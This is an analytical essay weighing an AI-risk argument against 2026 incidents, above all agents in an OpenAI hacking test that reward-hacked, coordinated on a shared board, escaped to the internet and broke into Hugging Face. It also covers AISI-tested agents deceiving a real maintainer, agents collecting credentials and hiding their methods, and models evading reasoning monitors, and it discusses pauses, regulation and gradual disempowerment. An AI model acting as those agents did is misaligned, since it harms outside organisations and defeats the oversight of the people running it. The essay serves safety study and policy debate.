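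This is an elaborate case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In an older example from OpenAI, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. That was harmless, but in July the same kind of failure damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test, because the agents went into other people's computers to look for ways to raise their score.

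Training probably made this more likely. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, and that some earned rewards by doing so. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained and copied the original and received a high reward. Rewarding a behaviour in training makes it more common, whether or not the developer notices. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack.

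The number of agents mattered too. As with careless operators, something any one agent is unlikely to do becomes likely when tens of thousands are running. And when agents share a message board, one that finds a security flaw can post it there, and hundreds of others can use it within hours.

The board also made agents more willing to go along with the group. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, and even as unethical, but joined because it seemed useful to the group. Of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval and a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part and left.

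### Missed warnings

The agents' behaviour had been building up for two months, and people at OpenAI saw parts of it.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training, and some reached the internet | An internal team noticed both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
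| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service, causing an outage | Staff repaired it and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 16 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
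| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the test and discover its link to the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. Staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the internal service as both a message board and a way into the wider network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not understand why the message board mattered. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier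 response.

OpenAI also took a long time to connect the attack with its own test. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection after asking Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face login details it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had stolen them.

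Hugging Face was much quicker, partly because it used AI to pick out real threats among its security alerts. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes. So defenders can work at roughly the agents' speed if they have prepared the right tools.

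### Similar incidents elsewhere

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Meta also said one or more of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

Agents also took unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given the agents fictional hacking challenges and access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions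 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting harmful code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. AISI called the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

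About 8% of the runs in AISI's tests went outside the limits of the test. Accounts of AI incidents rarely include such a rate, but this one doesn't carry over to everyday use because it comes from two hacking challenges under deliberately permissive conditions. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened during tests, and OpenAI had left off many of its usual protections. An agent asked to hack something is more likely to hack the wrong thing than one that manages a calendar. Still, the incidents involved several organisations, so one company's mistakes or one unusual model are unlikely to explain them. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every leading model AISI had recently tested for cheating had cheated.

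### How far the events bear out the argument

The July attack did not require a superintelligence. The agents misunderstood how their test worked and never found a reliable way to fool the scorer, and some ignored requests to stop blocking the others' work. Each agent was an instance of a model at or near the level of one already on public sale. Max H expected trouble at this stage of AI development.

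The agents were formidable because of how they combined. METR judged that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time, though METR was unsure how much of the coordination helped. This supports Max H's claim that ordinary components can add up to something much more capable. But Max H imagined a programmer connecting the components, whereas these agents connected themselves, after OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate. A developer who checked only the software it had built around the model would have missed the connections between the agents, which were the most important part of the system.

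The surrounding software can also restrain a model. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

Max H's picture of a process without much agency fits these incidents badly. The agents made plans, assigned one another tasks and changed course when something failed. OpenAI closed the agents' first route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July they had found another. Some agents began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, even when their own tasks didn't need them. This is close to the textbook description of power-seeking. Many also tried to hide how they had obtained their answers, although Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only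 rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the scorer.

Even the modest form of the third premise, that the program pursues what its operator typed or a clumsy version of it, needs some adjustment. OpenAI's instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this, which is why they went to such lengths. They had picked up the aim of getting a passing score from training, and they put that aim ahead of what the instructions asked for. It is still a much narrower aim than a secret plan to gain power. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test.

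The operator also differed from the careless organisations and individual programmers Max H worried about, since OpenAI had a security team, monitoring tools and staff on call. The fourth premise survives in a different form, because an organisation with good reason to stop a dangerous program let it continue when the people who saw the warnings did not recognise what they meant. A hobbyist with the same model would have had less oversight but far fewer agents. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the records, which gives some idea of how much activity there was.

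The harm fell far short of catastrophe. Forty-one servers is a small number, Hugging Face replaced the stolen passwords, and its public products kept working. The only lasting loss was that private code and data had been copied. The harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for information. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had shown they could alter Hugging Face's systems as well as read them, so a task that rewarded deleting data could have ended much worse. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital.

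The agents also gave up fairly easily once someone opposed them directly. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some mistook this for a technical fault and waited for the service to come back. Every attempt to switch the agents off worked. The July attack is therefore good evidence that a runaway process can start and go unnoticed, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a determined effort to stop it.

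### What the outside investigators could check

Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how it was told. The main check on it is METR's investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data, and METR praised OpenAI's openness.

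But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It limited the scope to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the behaviour in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves, and they had no mandate to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

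The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

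According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects this could take weeks or months. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR's findings about what the agents did and why are fairly solid, but outsiders have barely tested OpenAI's explanation of the causes or its claims about the fixes.

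### A warning shot or a containment failure

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the attack was a major warning shot and that she feared it might be the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical reward hack was a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer. She felt that the July attack was more than halfway from that to a full AI takeover.

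Cotra thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That forecast covers only the first step in a plausible path to disaster that she sketches. The hidden agents would then disable the systems that might detect them, recruit newer, more capable models, and gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same systems.

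Cotra's comparison is a judgement about how serious the attack felt, and there is no agreed way to measure how far it was from a takeover. The later steps of a takeover also require agents that want to remain in place and hide from people, and she acknowledges that the July agents weren't trying hard to do either. She argues that they easily could have if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer. If she is right, the attack points towards the deceptive, power-seeking systems that Max H expected to come later, and those systems may follow soon after agents like these.

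Others see a serious but familiar failure of security and training. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy were new but the methods were not, and that the remedies are old, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code and limiting what each password can unlock. On this view, OpenAI made fixable mistakes when it gave a persistent model impossible tasks, rewarded it for cheating, removed its safeguards and failed to monitor it. OpenAI has since made its test environments more isolated, begun to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible, and required closer monitoring of their reasoning. It also paused some training while it made these changes.

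OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the attack, so we would expect it to do well on this case. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue after an alert on 27 June.

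The two readings are partly compatible, and OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" while describing how it intends to prevent another. They differ on what the next failure will look like. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages and wrote out their reasoning in readable language, so investigators could reconstruct most of what had happened. Better monitoring should catch agents that behave like this, but it would help much less against agents that had learned to keep their plans out of the record, which is the case that worries Cotra.

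## Whether gradual progress leaves time to respond

People at OpenAI saw warning signs for two months but did not prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Max H expects much the same of society as a whole. The argument's first premise is that AI's abilities rise smoothly over months, which should give people time to notice trouble, but its sixth is that alignment research and regulation still come too late.

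### How smooth the rise has been

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Its later analysis found that the top score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

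Progress sped up in 2024, but the scores didn't jump. A small jump might not show up in the index, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1 model runs from 140.9 to 143.7, and the best models take more than two months to gain 2.8 points.

METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Growth has also sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It noted that developers had greatly scaled up their training without producing any very large jump. More recent estimates of the doubling time are around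 four months.

The highest figures are the least reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. A month later, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

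METR's human times are also uncertain. METR treats the average time people took on each task as exact, although some averages come from only a few attempts, and some tasks have only an estimate because nobody finished them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent pace.

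Progress looks slower on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

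Part of the explanation is that developers can train a model most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics. For work that needs judgement, people may well have more time than the benchmarks imply. This helps little in Max H's scenario, because many of the dangerous skills are also easy to mark. For example, a computer can check whether an attempted break-in worked. A program that is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it should is closer to what Max H feared than one that is good at both.

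The public figures also leave out unreleased models. METR's investigators saw some of these at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Even this faster pace is not a sudden leap, so the evidence so far supports the first premise.

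### When a steady rise produces a sudden change

A technology can improve gradually and still have sudden effects. The range of aeroplanes grew steadily after 1903, but for years the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was still by ship, which took more than four days. In 1919 an aeroplane had enough range to make the crossing, and the record fell to about sixteen hours.

Something similar happens whenever a task has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose that breaking into a company takes ten steps, and each new model is 10 percentage points more likely than the last to succeed at each step.

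| Success at each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at all ten steps | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% |

Anyone who tested only complete break-ins would see almost no successes from the first three models, but the fifth would succeed in more than a third of its attempts.

Self-copying programs have a sharper threshold. If each copy infects an average of 0.9 other machines, each generation is smaller than the last, and the outbreak averages ten machines in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If each copy infects an average of 1.1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of targets. One extra way of guessing passwords might make that difference, and it would be far too small an improvement to show up in an index built from dozens of tests.

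A single score also averages skills that improve at different rates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering, at 167. A model could pass a dangerous threshold in one skill while its overall score rose exactly on trend.

Price also matters because the number of agents made such a difference in July. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. If that is right, a careless operator with a fixed budget could suddenly run twenty times as many agents of about the same ability.

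### The case that a gradual rise is safer

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that when many people want a technology, somebody usually makes and uses a slightly worse version first, because it is easier to make. AI that is mediocre at research should therefore arrive before AI that is brilliant at it. By the same reasoning, weaker programs should already have wrecked a company or a network before any program can wreck the world.

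Yudkowsky replied that the world overlooks important opportunities all the time, so one team could find a crucial idea and get far ahead of everyone else. Another participant, Rob Bensinger, pointed out that no law of physics requires the first version of an invention to be weak, and that the first nuclear bombs could destroy cities. Rohin Shah answered that the bomb depended on entirely new physics and he knew of nothing comparable in AI.

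History partly supports both sides. AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in 38 technological trends and found ten events that produced large, clear ones, but it had deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. So far AI has behaved more as Christiano expected. The July agents were a weaker version of what people fear and did correspondingly less damage.

This period of weaker versions gives people time to study AI, draft rules and adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains that developers can also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example by having GPT-5 help with GPT-6. This depends on safety research being much easier to check than to do, and on each generation being only a little more capable than the last.

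The same reasoning can even count against slowing down early. If developers stop training for a few years while chip factories keep working, unused computing power accumulates (an "overhang"), and progress may leap when training resumes. A commenter on the post guessed that a six-month delay now would mean about three months less time later. Whether the delay helps depends on how much more researchers can learn in the later months, when the systems are more powerful. Another commenter thought the later time was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the delay a mistake.

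Other commenters were sceptical. One objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. Another saw no way for people to evaluate an AI smarter than themselves. If that is right, the plan of using each generation to check the next would fail, but it would matter less for Max H's scenario, which goes wrong before AI reaches that point.

Better AI also helps defenders. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI has restricted the model to approved security customers. If defenders get such tools first, they can fix flaws before a runaway program finds them. But a fix protects only people who install it, and many will be slow to do so.

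### Why people may not learn from the warnings

A warning shot helps only if people notice the failure, trace it to its cause and make a fix that will also work on a stronger system, and any of these steps can go wrong.

On 26 June 2026, METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed the report before METR published it. Eleven days after publication, OpenAI started the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the attack was an extreme case of the behaviour METR had described. OpenAI had an accurate warning before the tests began, but it seems to have treated cheating as a measurement problem. Few people would have guessed from a stolen answer in a coding test that the agents might break into another company.

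Lessons from weak systems may also stop applying as systems improve. After the July attack, OpenAI decided to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at getting past this kind of monitoring, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but OpenAI had relied on closer monitoring for only about three months before a new model began to weaken it.

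Gradual change can also make people complacent. Each release that causes no disaster is some evidence that the next will be safe, so developers naturally relax. But many small risks can add up to a large one. If a company makes twenty releases, each with a 3% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 46%. Even then, the first ten releases would probably cause none.

Finally, a developer that takes a warning seriously may fall behind one that doesn't. In November, PYMNTS reported that the lead in a widely used ranking of models had "changed hands again", from Google to Anthropic. With several companies so close, any of them could lose its place by pausing for a few months, and its rivals might repeat the mistake that led it to pause.

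Christiano, who made the best-known case that AI progress would be gradual, now thinks there may be very little time to respond. He has joined OpenAI's board, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He evidently doesn't think gradual progress makes AI safe, and he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones reports that most people who worry about these dangers still expect the extreme ones to be years away.

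### Responses that take weeks and responses that take years

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after the summer's incidents. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After one of OpenAI's agents got round a network restriction on 20 September, the company announced a wider pause within five days, which covered training and testing its most capable models with tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably followed its instructions in internal tests. About seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

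Stopping was a real sacrifice for companies in a close race, and it contradicts any claim that nobody will ever stop. But the companies themselves decided when to stop and restart. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It still paused for a few weeks in August. That suggests written commitments matter less than what a company's leaders think at the time, which is hard for outsiders to predict.

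Governments have moved more slowly. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for most of its rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing. In July 2026, a few days before those rules were due to apply, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In Illinois, mandatory audits of AI developers begin in 2028. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. For now, as Mother Jones points out, investigators such as METR see only what the companies choose to show them.

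METR's trend gives a rough idea of how much AI might change during each kind of response. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. Over two years, that is 64-fold growth with a doubling time of four months and about 11-fold growth with a doubling time of seven months.

| Time | Example | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
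|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's training pause in August | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 7 weeks | From shelving GPT-6.1 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 2 years | A law's path from adoption to application | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 40 months | The EU's high-risk duties, from August 2024 to December 2027 | About 1,000-fold | About 50-fold |

If lawmakers write rules for current AI systems, the systems will be very different by the time the rules take effect. The EU's 16-month postponement alone is long enough for 16-fold growth at the faster rate.

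However, task length is not a measure of danger. A program that can do a month of bookkeeping unaided is not hundreds of times as dangerous as one that can manage an hour, and the Slammer worm caused widespread damage even though it couldn't do any useful work. A late law may also still be a good one, since a requirement to isolate test systems from the internet, for example, makes as much sense for a model with a horizon of a year as for one with a horizon of a day. Some regulation is already in force, since the AI Act's separate rules for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

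Regulators can also act quickly when they have the authority. Five weeks after the flash crash of 2010, the SEC approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. It could do this because it supervised the exchanges, which already had systems for halting trades. No regulator has comparable control over AI developers.

### What a slowdown would buy

A pause is useful only if people do something with the time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much using that time might help. The model follows two countries, one six months behind the other, through a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering in AI research and ends when AI surpasses top human scientists in every field.

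The risk of catastrophe in any month has two sources. One is having a powerful model in use, and the other is training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research reduces both:

monthly risk = (risk from the current model + risk from advancing) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at normal effort adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts later risks to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. Meanwhile, computing power doubles every six months, whether or not anyone uses it for research.

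Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single country that never slows down, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The length of the takeoff and most of the other inputs are also assumptions. The results are useful for comparing policies, but they are not forecasts.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If both carry on to the end |
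|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and uses its customers' share of computing power as before, but moves research into safety | 29% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

A year-long pause helps far more if the leader uses it for safety research. Waiting alone achieves little, because the same dangers are still there when training resumes. The low figures assume that the first country to finish can somehow protect the world from the other's AI. The last column shows how much this assumption matters. Without it, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk.

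The pauses of 2026 were much shorter. On Gan's figures, two weeks of normal safety research would reduce later monthly risks by about 4%, or about 8% if the developer moved all its research computing to safety. With no rival, that would lower the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74% or 72%, respectively. The real pauses may have helped more, because they let companies fix specific faults in their test environments. But they were too short to teach companies much about how to make AI safe in general.

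Waiting for clear danger before slowing down can make matters worse. In the model, three-quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months of the takeoff, so a rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk reached a ceiling would take effect near the end. The other country would then have time to catch up while both had extremely dangerous systems. Under such a rule, the risk from the leader alone falls from 75% to 65%, but the world's risk rises from 80% to 97% if the rival keeps racing.

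A joint pause avoids this, but it becomes harder to maintain. Because computing power keeps growing, a country that cheated could close the same gap faster the longer the pause lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Each side then has less time to discover cheating and respond, so inspections have to become more thorough and more expensive. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree to pause.

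The model deals with governments and a later stage of AI than Max H had in mind. It leaves out careless programmers and freely downloadable models, which would make a pause harder to enforce, and repeated negotiations, which might make agreement easier. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 months to 36 raises the risk that remains after the leader's best solo pause from 29% to 49%, so the benefit of pausing depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

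### When the sixth premise holds

Whether people respond in time depends on what they have to do. If a runaway program is using a model on a company's own servers, somebody has to notice and switch it off. OpenAI failed to notice for nine days in July, but acted quickly once it understood what was happening. It acted quickly again in September, and neither response required a new law. This kind of response fails if the damage takes only minutes, or if the program has already moved to machines the company doesn't control.

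It also fails once anyone can download an equally capable model, which Epoch estimates happens about four months after the best closed models reach that level. In those four months, defenders would have to find the flaws the model could exploit, persuade people to install the fixes, and disconnect whatever they could not fix. A two-year legislative process would take about six times as long.

The sixth premise is therefore most plausible if a dangerous ability spreads to open models, earlier failures seemed too minor to justify expensive preparations, and governments need new legislation before they can act. All three conditions are realistic. The premise is much weaker if only a few companies have the dangerous models and their leaders want to stop, or if the necessary defences are things like backups and timely software updates, which people have other reasons to want.

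Max H was probably right that alignment research would not provide a decisive solution in time. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. But stopping a program with clumsy goals is easier than solving alignment, and better isolation would probably have prevented the July attack.

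## Gradual loss of human influence as a slower failure

A runaway program like Max H's would do obvious damage, and for a while somebody could switch it off. A gradual takeoff could also end badly without obvious damage or a program that somebody could switch off. AI systems could spend years taking over the work of companies, governments and the media, mostly doing what their owners asked, until people had little say in what happened to them. Nothing would have to rebel or break down, though some versions of this scenario do end in a sudden collapse.

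### Optimising what people can measure

Christiano described an early version of this failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first of its two parts depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps Bob much less in deciding whether Alice would make society better, because the results take years and are hard to interpret. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, by searching through vast numbers of strategies for whatever raises a score.

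One of his examples is reported crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. Better street lighting would prevent a tenth of the burglaries, cutting reports to 540. A longer, more confusing reporting form would prevent none, but if only 40% of victims completed it, reports would fall to 400. A system that selects whichever policy most reduces reported crime would choose the form.

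The police could respond by adding a second measure, such as a survey of how safe residents feel. The system might then keep news of burglaries from the public. Each correction works for a while, but Christiano expects the systems to become too complex for people to correct by reasoning alone. People would then give that job to AI too, which would need its own measurable target. The errors are also hard to notice, because the city learns about burglaries from reports, and a policy that suppresses reports removes the evidence that it has failed.

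Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Voters might demand reform without knowing what to change, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

The July attack on Hugging Face began with the same kind of failure, because the agents pursued a passing score rather than the test's purpose. But people discovered that failure because it harmed another company. Christiano's argument depends on failures that stay hidden or seem tolerable for years, and he gives reasons to expect them but no evidence that they are happening.

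### Influence-seeking and a sudden breakdown

The second part of *What failure looks like* adds the possibility of AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training searches through a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because developers will then trust it with more work. If developers favour systems that seem honest and helpful, they also reward systems that only pretend to be. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it "very plausible" that they would appear by default.

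These systems would behave well as long as doing so brought them more influence. Meanwhile, society would come to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then cause a few of them to fail, which would put others in situations unlike any in their training, and those would start to fail too. The influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating, since they would now gain more by competing for control of whatever remained.

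This part therefore relies on power-seeking, and it ends about as suddenly as Max H's scenario. It belongs with the dangers that Max H expected to come later, even though it happens in a gradual takeoff and needs no single dominant superintelligence. The first part is the better example of a slow failure. Its systems mislead people only because doing so raises a score.

Christiano also points out that if people fix every minor failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would lead them to pay for stronger protection.

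### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system sought power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because institutions need them. The paper argues that this second kind matters more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

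People influence the economy as both workers and customers. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies sell coffee because people have wages to spend on it, and they pay those wages because they need workers. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

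This might not look like a decline at first, and rising wages would not show that workers were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. Automating some tasks can make human work more valuable while many others still require people, but once few tasks require people, too many workers compete for them.

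Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law without constant force. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it also continued to tax its citizens heavily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive to its citizens too. It might also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, with machines that do not, and use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

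The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that ruined the people who believed them have usually died out with those people, which limited the harm. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts became training data for other models. A few lines of prompting could later make an unrelated model, Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney.

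Having one institution keep the others in check would protect people only as long as that institution remained on their side. A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, for instance, but citizens would then depend on the government for money while it depended much less on them. AI companies could also spend some of their wealth on lobbying and advertising to weaken the taxes, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public opinion.

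### How people could become richer and still lose control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second through competition for things in fixed supply.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 90 of them. Output then grows tenfold, but people's share falls to 15%. They now have 150 units, two-thirds more than before, and can buy more of anything that factories can make in greater numbers. But the amount of land is fixed, so if everyone spends the same proportion of their money on it, people's share of land falls from 90% to 15%. Energy and raw materials could become scarce for people in a similar way if AI systems had profitable uses for them.

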